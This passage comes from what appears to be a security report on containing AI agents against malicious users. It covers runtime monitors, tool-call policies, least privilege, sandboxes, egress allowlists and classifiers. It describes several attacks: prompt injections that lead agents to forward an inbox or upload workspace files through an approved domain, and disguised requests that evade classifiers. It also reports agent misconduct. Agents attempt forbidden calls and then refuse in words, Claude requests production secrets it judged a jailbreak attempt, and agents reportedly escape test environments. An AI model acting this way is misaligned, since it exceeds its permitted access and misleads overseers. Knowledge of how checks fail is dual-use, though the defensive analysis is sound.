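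- It applies to each run separately. A system obeys the rule exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ that the system can produce.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P fails for an unfinished run, it fails for every continuation of that run. The monitor cannot foresee the future, and the run might stop at any moment.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) fails, then P already fails for the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*.

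Rules with these features are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some definite bad thing never happens, such as sending a message after reading a file. The rule "every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because a seller who has not delivered yet may still do so. A monitor can block a paid seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

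These features are necessary but not sufficient, since the monitor must also be able to prevent the bad step. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing even if it stops the program.

**Why a transfer limit qualifies.** Suppose an agent may transfer no more than X per day. The monitor keeps a running total *s* of the day's transfers. It allows a proposed transfer of amount *v* only if *s* + *v* ≤ X, and then adds *v* to *s*. With a limit of $10,000 and $7,000 already sent, it would block a transfer of $4,000 but allow one of $2,500. The rule applies to one run at a time, no later transfer can undo an excess, and any violation would occur at an identifiable step. The monitor needs only the amounts and a trustworthy clock. It can enforce this kind of cap exactly,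 blocking every transfer that would exceed the limit and no others. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this for daily limits on each recipient.

The proof covers only the transfers that the monitor counts. In discussing the rule on sending messages, Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send one, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. This is the same problem as guardscope's unchecked paths. The length of the run also matters, because a monitor that resets its total at the start of each session enforces a limit per session, whatever the employer intended.

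A monitor that checks only an agent's steps cannot tell whether the agent has broken the rule "do nothing that serves a fraud". Imagine two runs in which the payment agent opens an invoice, matches it to a supplier record and pays $2,500. In one run the supplier delivered the goods, and in the other the supplier does not exist. That difference lies outside the run and the steps are identical, so the monitor must treat both runs alike and will either block the honest payment or allow the fraudulent one.

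Intent also lies outside the run. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) ties the purpose of an action to the plan that led someone to choose it. The same action can belong to an honest plan or a dishonest one, so the paper focuses on audits after the event, when an auditor often knows enough to tell which.

A monitor cannot reliably enforce a ban on fraud, or any other rule, if it lacks the facts needed to detect violations. If it had a reliable source for whether each supplier was real, "pay no sham supplier" would be as enforceable as a transfer limit. Ray's theorem establishes what a gate can enforce given the yes-or-no facts it reliably receives. Without such a source, a person or a model has to estimate the answer, so enforcement is no longer guaranteed and there is a trade-off between missed violations and false positives.

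Ray's experiments suggest that the trade-off can be steep. Ray had 23 models judge 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals, all short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and then set each judge's threshold to keep its expected miss rate below a target. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, mainly because half of the 35 attacks is too few for the method to certify so low a rate. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. Stronger judges with more context would probably do better. A malicious user's request may be harder to judge than these instructions, because it need not conflict with anything else the user has asked for.

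Tests of recent monitors show the same limit. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a monitor that admits only authenticated records and confines file deletions to an authorised scope. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the scope was deleted in 1,350 trials. But files inside the scope were deleted in 31 of the 42 trials that tested the misuse of legitimate authority. The monitor had applied its rules correctly, but no rule covered whether a permitted deletion was a good idea.

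*Kairos* (2026) argues that because a monitor cannot specify intent in advance, one that can only allow or block actions must sometimes block legitimate work or allow an attack. Its own design can delay an action before it takes effect. Delaying a payment gives someone time to phone the supplier, but the delay itself adds no information.

**Violations that no single run reveals.** Some rules lack Schneider's first feature because a violation appears only when one compares runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different slots depending on whether a busy hour is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting, each offer looks innocent, but the difference between them leaks the secret. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines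 one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no leaks of this kind. None of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

Harm through repetition, such as the mass complaints in the phone study, is easier to handle. A monitor can treat everything an account does as one run and count the complaints, so "no more than 20 complaints a week" becomes the same sort of rule as a transfer limit. Similarly, in a small-scale test by Pandey and colleagues, a live agent took steps in 22 of 60 trials that were individually permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that considered the steps together eliminated the problem, while one that checked only whether each step fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference.

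An employer who cannot enforce "serve no fraud" can enforce a rule close to it. Schneider points out that a monitor may apply a stricter rule that implies the one wanted, although this also blocks some acceptable runs. For example, a rule that forbids all payments prevents all payment fraud. A more practical rule is to pay only suppliers that the purchasing department has verified, which turns an outside fact into a record that the monitor can read. This rule delays payments to honest new suppliers and does not stop payments on false invoices from verified ones. It also depends on the record being correct. *Agenra* acknowledges the equivalent weakness in its own design, where a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. In Case A, the rule stops the sham supplier only if the employee who wants the payment cannot also add the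 supplier to the list.

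## Limits on tools and permissions

A list of verified suppliers restricts one argument of one tool. Arguments are the details the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as the payee and the amount of a payment. An operator can also set permissions more coarsely by choosing which tools the agent has. A payment agent with no tool for editing supplier records cannot add a supplier through its harness, whatever its user asks. The tools use credentials (keys and logins) to reach a bank, a database or a mailbox. If the agent's bank key works for only one account, the bank will reject a payment from any other account, even when the harness lets the request through.

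Popular software for building agents covers the choice of tools better than it covers their arguments. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of two general frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let the operator choose the agent's tools, and Stripe also offers keys with restricted powers. By default, none of the three checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain ran a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number had the right form. A gate that compared the account with a list of verified ones blocked the same call. (Stripe's own servers may check more than its public code does.)

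Credentials often allow more access than the job requires. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that summarises the issues in one engineering project may hold a key that can read many projects. The database treats every read with that key as valid.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual rule for setting permissions is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They expected this mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but they also warned that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

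Two of their other principles apply more directly to dishonest users. Under separation of privilege, an action needs two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so one person's breach of trust is not enough. Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless a rule grants it. Mellafe Zuvic's gate shows why the default matters. An early version let through an amount that was not a number, because such a value does not exceed any limit. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a number within the permitted range.

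Models do not reliably limit themselves to the least privilege a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that mainstream agents commonly choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that temporary tool failures make this worse. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios and found that displaying each tool's privilege cut such choices by up to half. But these labels are an internal control, because they work only through the model's own choice. A compliant agent will pick the powerful tool if its user asks for it, so the operator has to withhold the tool.

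Restricting a user's permissions does little good if the user can direct an agent that has broader ones. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so it let the compiler overwrite the records.

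The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users could then send the output only to files they held a token for.

The insider who had an agent delete firewall logs exploited the same weakness. Checking his permissions as well as the agent's would have stopped him.

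Users who abuse their own access are harder to stop. Suppose the employee in Case A may submit invoices but not release payments. An agent that releases a payment at the employee's request is then a confused deputy, and the fix is to check the employee's permissions before using the company's. But if the employee's job includes releasing payments, the request will pass that check. Separating the agent's authority from the employee's doesn't help either, because the employee is using only their own authority.

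### How a policy decides on one tool call

Policy languages turn permissions into rules that a program can check. Toyoda and colleagues list several, including some that track where data came from and one built on a logic-programming language. The language in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is among the easier ones to follow. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments.

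In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has e-mailed. The list tells the agent to summarise the user's recent e-mails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the agent obeys it by calling the e-mail tool. Progent then takes these steps:

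1. It collects the rules that concern the e-mail tool.
2. It tests any "forbid" rules first. If the call's arguments meet the conditions of one, it blocks the call.
3. It tests the "allow" rules. If the arguments meet the conditions of one, the call goes ahead.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

The policy has no rule for sending e-mail, so the call fails at the last step. Progent returns an error message, and the agent continues its task. Its next call is to post the summary to Slack. One rule allows Slack messages if the recipient is the user, so this call goes ahead. Neither decision involves a model, and the same call under the same policy always has the same result.

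Writing rules by hand for every request is impractical, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request. The model also proposes changes as the agent learns more, for instance when a to-do list turns out to require Slack. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then checks whether the new rules would allow any tool call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

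This works well against hijackers. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the experiment approved every proposed expansion of the policy. When the policy was written from the request and never changed, the rate fell to 2.5%. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which the attacker adapted to a defence of this kind. That test used a single attack template, which Progent withstood.

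None of these figures applies to malicious users, because Shi and colleagues assume that the request is benign. Suppose the employee in Case A asks the agent to pay $2,500 to the sham supplier. A model that writes a good least-privilege policy for this request will allow that fraudulent payment and little else. Requiring approval for expansions does not help if the user approves them. The policy-writing model might refuse an openly criminal request, but that protection would depend on the model's judgement rather than on a limit on permissions.

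Other systems also depend on whoever supplies the policy. *AgentCap* (2026) guarantees that a tool call takes effect only if it satisfies the policy, but acknowledges that this cannot make up for a policy that permits too much. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. If the user is malicious, someone else must grant the permissions. *AC4A* (2026) assumes that users grant them but notes that in a company, supervisors or the legal department could do so instead.

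### Policies that the user cannot widen

Progent lets an organisation write such rules as fixed policies, which take priority over those derived from the request. If the fixed policies neither allow nor forbid a call, the policy derived from the request applies. An employer who wants to keep the agent from paying unknown suppliers must therefore forbid such payments explicitly, rather than just leave them off a list of allowed ones. The AgentDojo experiment did not test this protection, since its fixed policies allowed some harmless reading tools and forbade nothing.

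Millstone and colleagues tested a policy that the agent's user cannot widen, and their threat model includes an attacker who controls the task. Whoever is responsible for a data source writes an owner policy, and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow it. A proxy between the agent and the data applies both policies. It can block a call, narrow a query or remove fields from the result before the model receives it. The proxy receives the calling agent's identity from the platform, so the model cannot get looser rules by claiming to be a different agent.

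The researchers, who work for the data company Redpanda, gave four models 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests. A run failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. With six data-handling rules in the prompt, 57.6% of runs failed without the proxy and 0.2% failed with it. The prompt rules made the agents disclose less in their answers but had little effect on their actions. Forbidden changes took effect in 8.1% of runs without the rules, in 5.5% with them, and in none once the proxy was added.

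On 20 of the tasks, another model played an adversary that could reword the request after each reply. This setup resembles an attack by a malicious user who cannot control the harness. The adversary caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs without the proxy and in 0.9% with it.

The share of tasks the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The drop is not a false-positive rate, and the effect on ordinary work remains unclear, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy was meant to deny or hold back, and only five were requests it should have left entirely alone. The proxy also could not stop every disclosure. In four answers, the agent reconstructed a protected value from other information, even though the value itself had never reached the model.

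These limits require someone other than the user to control the policy, so the harness cannot enforce them in Cases B and C. In Case B, least privilege on the victim's network can still limit how much a single stolen login can reach. In Case C, the messaging platform and the shop still decide what the user's account may do.

### The GAP benchmark

In *Mind the GAP* (February 2026), Cartagena and Teixeira measured the effect of limits on tool calls when a forbidden request comes from the user. They tested six models in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each domain had mock tools, planted personal data and a few "contracts", which are written rules about who may call which tool with which arguments.

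In seven scenarios per domain, the user sought restricted data. Some users claimed false authority or invented an emergency, and others simply asked. Two further scenarios per domain were legitimate. The researchers used three system prompts and two wordings of each request, and ran every combination three times in each of three modes:

- **Unmonitored:** there were no contracts.
- **Observed:** the contracts logged violations but did not intervene.
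- **Enforced:** the contracts blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned.

Excluding errors left 17,420 runs. For runs with a forbidden request, the table gives the share in which the agent attempted at least one forbidden call, across all three modes.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety instructions | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
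| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

Claude's rates were low largely because it often used no tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models attempted something forbidden 76% to 89% of the time. DeepSeek unexpectedly improved under the prompt that encouraged tool use, also mainly because it made fewer calls.

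**Refusals after forbidden calls.** Even with safety instructions in the prompt, agents in 219 runs attempted a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message. All six models produced such runs. The agent attempted one forbidden call in 167 of them and two in the other 52. Almost half were in the legal domain, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality readily trigger a verbal refusal. Some of these agents may have looked at the data and then declined to pass it on, which is better than handing it over. But in a real system the query would already have run, and a safeguard that checks only the final message would have missed it.

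Enforcement had no detectable effect on how often any model attempted a forbidden call, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. Enforcement did reduce leaks, which the researchers defined as runs where the agent attempted a forbidden call and planted personal data appeared in its answer. Under the neutral prompt, leaks fell in all six models, with drops ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM.

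This is expected if the limit, rather than the model, prevents the harmful action. A contract acts on a call only after the model has chosen to make it. The models had no sign that enforcement was on until a contract denied a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. Enforcement could therefore hardly have changed the attempt rate, so the result is weak evidence on whether limits discourage models over longer periods. That question does not matter for a compliant agent, because it would attempt the forbidden call every time and the contract would block each attempt.

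In one enforced run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning, then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It asked for four production secrets, including a database password, and the contracts blocked the requests. In the unmonitored mode, Claude would have received the secrets.

Enforcement did not eliminate leaks. Judging from the published averages, a little over a third of GLM's enforced runs under the neutral prompt still leaked, presumably because some data came through permitted calls or escaped the patterns used to remove it. There were also false positives in 3.8% of the legitimate runs, where the agent made a call that the rules classed as forbidden. DeepSeek accounted for most of these. In one case, it found the single setting it had to check and then requested the entire configuration as well, so blocking the second call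 would not have affected the user.

The attempt rates are dated because AI companies have since released newer models, but a contract has the same effect on a given call whichever model makes it.

### A written policy for the payment agent

Suppose the employer in Case A adopts the following policy, and the employee cannot change it:

1. **Tools.** The agent can read invoices, orders and supplier records, and it can make payments. It has no tool for editing records.
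2. **Approved suppliers.** A payment may go only to the bank account on file for a supplier that the purchasing department has approved.
3. **Role.** The user must belong to the accounts team and must not have placed the order. The company's login system supplies the user's identity.
4. **Invoice match.** The supplier and the amount must match an open order and a delivery that someone outside the accounts team has confirmed.
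5. **Default.** The system blocks everything else.

Progent's language can express the supplier rule, which compares an argument in the tool call with a list. The role and invoice rules depend on facts outside the call, so they need a policy engine with reliable access to the company's records. The design by Millstone and colleagues allows for such rules, but their experiment did not cover approvals or running totals.

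The employee now asks the agent to pay $2,500 to the sham supplier. The agent complies and calls the payment tool, but the system blocks the call because the payee is not on the list. Claiming the payment is urgent makes no difference, because the rule does not depend on the employee's explanation. The agent cannot add the supplier to the list either, because it has no tool for that. If the employee asks it to pay a genuine supplier's invoice into a different account, the system blocks that payment too, because the account does not match the one on file.

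To get the money out, the employee would need help from purchasing and from whoever confirms deliveries. This separation of privilege means there is again a colleague who might refuse.

The policy must still be complete. *Agenra* states that its monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. If the employer forgets the invoice rule, the agent can pay an approved supplier any amount, even if the supplier has provided nothing in return.

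Even a complete policy will allow a fraudulent payment that needs the same permissions as an honest one. Suppose a real, approved supplier bills for more consulting work than it did, and the manager who confirms the work is in on the scheme. The order exists, the amounts match and the employee has the right role.

Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. Let H be the set of calls that honest work requires, and M the set that the harmful task requires. A policy that never obstructs honest work must allow every call in H, so H ⊆ A(P). It stops the harmful task only if it blocks at least one call in M. The strictest policy that doesn't obstruct honest work allows only the calls in H, which is perfect least privilege. Even that policy can stop the harmful task only if M contains a call that honest work never requires.

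Paying the sham supplier involves such a call, because honest work never requires a payment to an unapproved account. Paying the crooked consultant does not, so the employer could block that payment only by going below H, for example by banning payments for consulting. That would also block payments to honest consultants.

Permissions that change over time provide only limited protection. The Frontier Model Forum lists "adaptive least privilege", in which the agent receives a permission only when a task needs it and loses it straight afterwards, as an open research question. This would shorten the time in which a stolen credential is useful. But the employee in Case A can make the fraudulent request during the agent's normal work, when the agent must have permission to pay.

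## Sandboxes and network limits

Checking a payee against a list works because a payment tool does only one thing. A coding agent's main tool, by contrast, runs any command the model writes, and that command can start other programs that open files and network connections. Nobody can list every harmful command in advance, so a sandbox lets programs run but limits what they can access.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute tests agents for dangerous capabilities. The model and the harness stay outside the sandbox, and the harness sends commands into it. The institute describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host (the machine it runs on), and what the agent can contact over the network. An agent may be unable to damage its host but still have unrestricted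 internet access, so calling it "sandboxed" does little to establish how isolated it is. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox is effective only if all the relevant effects pass through it, a condition familiar from Anderson's reference monitor.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host they share with the program inside. A program needs a kernel to open files or use the network, and the most important difference is whether that kernel is the host's or the sandbox's own.

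A **process sandbox** runs the program on the host, but the host's kernel blocks some of its requests, such as writing outside one folder. A **container** gives the program its own view of files, other programs and the network. The program still sends its requests directly to the host's kernel, which is why Google Cloud warned that traditional Linux containers are not sandboxes. A flaw in the host's kernel may let the program escape from either kind. A **virtual machine** has its own kernel, which a program called a hypervisor separates from the host.

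gVisor, which Google Cloud introduced for containers, falls in between. It is an imitation kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles the contained program's requests itself and makes only a few restricted requests to the real kernel. According to its documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels to escape, and the two share no code.

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) compared the start-up times of several sandboxing tools, including their own process sandbox. Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

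| Kind | Example | Kernel that receives the program's requests | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Sandlock | Host's | 6 ms |
| Process sandbox | firejail, bubblewrap | Host's | 30 ms |
| Container | Docker, run without administrator rights | Host's | 300 ms |
| Container with an imitation kernel | gVisor | gVisor's | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine | Firecracker | Its own | 100 ms |

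By these figures, a small virtual machine isolates better than an ordinary container and starts sooner. But the host must set aside memory for it and boot a second kernel.

### Egress control and credentials

A sandbox that isolates only files or only the network leaves a gap. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access.

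Egress control usually relies on an allowlist of approved domains. A proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that relays the agent's connections, enforces the list. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a strict version in which the agent's virtual machine has no network card and can reach the network only through the proxy. For a domain on the list, the proxy looks up the IP address itself, refuses it if it belongs to a private network, and otherwise connects to that exact address. Because the lookup happens on the host, the agent cannot hide data in lookups of its own. A connection to any other domain waits up to two minutes for a person at the host to approve it. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, must also allow each connection and sign a record of the decision.

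Tracekit Box similarly keeps credentials outside the virtual machine, which holds only a placeholder for each key. The proxy swaps in the real key only when a request goes to the site the key is for, so the placeholder is useless anywhere else. Claude Code on the web, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on remote servers, uses a similar method for code repositories. A proxy checks the agent's request, for example to confirm that it changes only the branch of the code the agent was assigned, and then attaches the real login.

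These arrangements prevent an agent from stealing a key, but not from using it. If the proxy attaches the bank key to every request, a payment agent that never sees the key can still order a fraudulent payment. Against a malicious user, checking how the agent uses the key therefore matters more than keeping the key secret.

There is little direct evidence on how well such designs withstand attacks. Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its maker's end-to-end checks, but those confirm that its features work, which is easier than withstanding a determined adversary. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 pairings of attack and safeguard. The sources had directly assessed only 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon. These figures cover every type of safeguard, so they don't show how well sandboxes in particular work.

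### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, examined what a program in a closed environment can still send out. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Confining the service means ensuring that it can transmit information only to its caller.

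Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- **Storage channels** are files and other stored data that the service can write and its owner can read.
- **Legitimate channels** carry information that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. A dishonest service can encode confidential data in the amount.
- **Covert channels** were never meant for communication. For example, the service can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can observe the changes in speed.

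Forbidding the service to call any other program, including the operating system, would be enough to prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer would work out the bill, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. Where even this is too demanding, the customer can limit how much information a covert channel carries.

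If a bill is limited to *k* possible amounts, it can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, and *n* bills can carry at most *n* log₂ *k* bits. With ten permitted amounts, each bill carries at most about 3.3 bits, so a service would need at least 39 bills to leak a 128-bit key.

But a single bill could reveal whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, since a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that this matters much more when the confined program is a capable agent. An ordinary program has no reason to pick out the most damaging fact, but an agent can identify it and use the whole channel to send it. Limiting how much information leaks then doesn't limit the harm, unless the channel is too small to carry even that one fact. The argument is theoretical, but its main assumption is easy to meet when the user is malicious,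 because the user can tell a compliant agent which fact to send.

Lampson's definition also doesn't restrict what a program can send to its caller. That is harmless in his example because the caller owns the data. But if the caller is a malicious user, a perfectly confined agent may still give them everything it can read. The operator therefore has to control what enters the sandbox as well as what leaves it.

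### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it contains Claude in three products. The account is unusually useful evidence because it includes the failures.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Files within reach | Temporary files for one session | Most of the computer for reading, the project folder for writing | Folders the user selects |
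| Whom the design mainly protects | Anthropic and its other customers | The user | The user |
| Who can widen the limits | Anthropic | User, though an organisation can block some changes | User, within limits an organisation may set |

The claude.ai container uses gVisor, and its files disappear after each session. Anthropic built it to protect its own infrastructure and to prevent customers from accessing one another's data. It is the only one of the three designs that treats the user as a possible attacker.

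Claude Code needs the user's own files and programs, so its isolation has to be looser. Its sandbox blocks network access by default and asks the user to approve new domains. It also cut permission prompts by 84%, which helps because people who see many prompts stop reading them. The limits still depend on the user's cooperation. *Sandboxing*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, explains that the user can add folders and domains, and can let a command run outside the sandbox if it fails inside. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default gives a warning and continues without it. An organisation can make the sandbox compulsory, prevent failed commands from being rerun outside it and block unapproved domains without asking the user. But the user can still add to the organisation's list of folders that commands may write to. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the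 programs they start. When Claude controls the screen to operate other applications, it works on the user's real desktop.

Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. Its virtual machine contains only a settings folder and the folders the user selects, while login credentials stay on the host. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out because a start-up failure had made the product unusable, but it kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal.

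The stronger isolation meant that companies' security software could no longer monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy was to export logs afterwards, which does not replace live monitoring. A company worried about dishonest employees might reasonably prefer weaker isolation that lets it monitor what happens inside.

### The credential exercise

In the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude Code sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing looked unusual because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would also have sent them.

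For the theft to work, the agent had to read the credentials file and then connect to the outside address. A file boundary prevents the read and egress control prevents the connection, whatever the reason for the request. Either would have been enough here. However, a file boundary protects only the files that someone has thought to exclude, and Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default. Egress control protects every file, but only against transfers to unapproved destinations.

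All 25 runs used one prompt at one company, and Anthropic does not report repeating them with both boundaries in place. Its conclusion that only the environment could have stopped the theft therefore rests on reasoning about how the boundaries work. That is a sound basis for rules this simple, but "only" is slightly too strong. A monitor that blocked every outgoing credential, whatever the user wanted, could also have worked, because it too would apply a fixed limit without judging intent.

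A malicious employee's agent would face the same obstacles, provided that the company controls the settings. But the employee could still copy the credentials file by hand, since the sandbox restricts only the agent. To protect the credentials from an insider, the company has to keep them where the employee can't read them either, for instance on a server that the employee can use but not inspect.

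### The leak through an approved domain

Egress control itself failed in another incident, which a third party reported to Anthropic. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their domain was on the allowlist. An attacker's file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so the data left through what Lampson calls a legitimate channel.

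Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a grant of every function reachable at that domain, whereas it had thought of the list as places the agent may contact. A task may need only one of the functions reachable there. In Case A, the payment agent has to reach the bank, but approving the bank's domain permits every payment that the agent's key allows. The rule on suppliers still has to distinguish the sham supplier from the others.

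Limiting access more narrowly requires the proxy to check more than a request's destination. Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the credential issued to that session. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can restrict an agent to certain pages and types of request within a domain. Such checks generally require the proxy to decrypt the traffic, so the programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's security certificate. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data out of the sandbox.

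A safeguard that can read an agent's traffic must still determine whether that traffic is harmful. Ghosh writes that Tracekit Box restricts who the agent may talk to, "not what it says", and that an approved site may pass data on to others.

Anthropic also observed that the widely used components, such as gVisor and the hypervisor, held up, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. An operator with a strong virtual machine may therefore gain more from testing the software around it than from further strengthening the machine itself.

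### Whom a sandbox protects

A sandbox protects the host and anything else it keeps out of the agent's reach. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who controls the program inside the sandbox still has any access the sandbox grants. If the agent is allowed to contact an outside person or company, the sandbox does not protect them from what the agent sends.

Stronger isolation does not remove this limit, but there are good reasons to want it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that agents had left Anthropic's and OpenAI's test environments and hacked other organisations. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that OpenAI's agents worked around their restrictions, while Anthropic's environment had mistakenly been connected to the internet.

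*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to contain an agent even if it takes over its whole virtual machine. A second virtual machine checks the agent's file and network requests, keeps the credentials and writes the logs. The processor's hardware separates the two machines from each other and from the host. In tests on a development board, network throughput fell by 51% to 70%, which the researchers expect to matter little for typical tasks. But the design defends a well-meaning user against an agent, and it relies on that user to choose the policy. Its guarantees also exclude the misuse of remote services that the policy permits.

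In **Case B**, a sandbox on the customer's machine would protect the customer's files from the agent, but the customer would decide which networks the agent could attack. The developer could impose an allowlist only if it hosted the agent. A list limited to software registries, for example, would block a direct connection to the victim's network. It would also hamper security testers who have their clients' permission, and the customer could avoid it if the developer also offered the model for use in the customer's own harness.

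Airlock's hardware can also prove to a remote party which software a protected virtual machine started with. Before serving the model, a developer could in principle require proof that the virtual machine started with an approved sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues do not propose this use, and they exclude physical attacks, which a customer who owns the machine is well placed to attempt.

In **Case C**, only the user could install a sandbox. It might keep the agent from deleting the user's files or leaking their passwords, which would make the scam operation safer for the user to run but would not protect the recipients. Scam messages and honest ones go to the same messaging service through the same function, so an egress rule could stop the scam messages only by blocking the service altogether.

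## Classifiers that read requests and answers

A scam message differs from an honest one only in its content. A classifier reads that content, or the model's internal activity while the model writes, and scores how likely the content is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software withholds the answer. Tool calls are also text that the model writes, so a classifier in the model service can stop one before the harness receives it. In the Case B break-in, the customer cannot remove such a classifier.

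### Inputs, outputs and exchanges

An **input classifier** reads the user's prompt before the model answers. An **output classifier** reads only the answer, usually while the model is still writing it, so that the service can cut it off partway. An **exchange classifier** reads the prompt and the answer together.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The researchers defined permitted and forbidden kinds of content in a "constitution" and used it to generate artificial training examples. When a new threat appeared, they could revise the constitution and generate more examples. The system refused 0.38% of queries in real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

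Each of these classifiers read only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the input classifier missed requests scattered in pieces that the model had to assemble, and the output classifier missed answers in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

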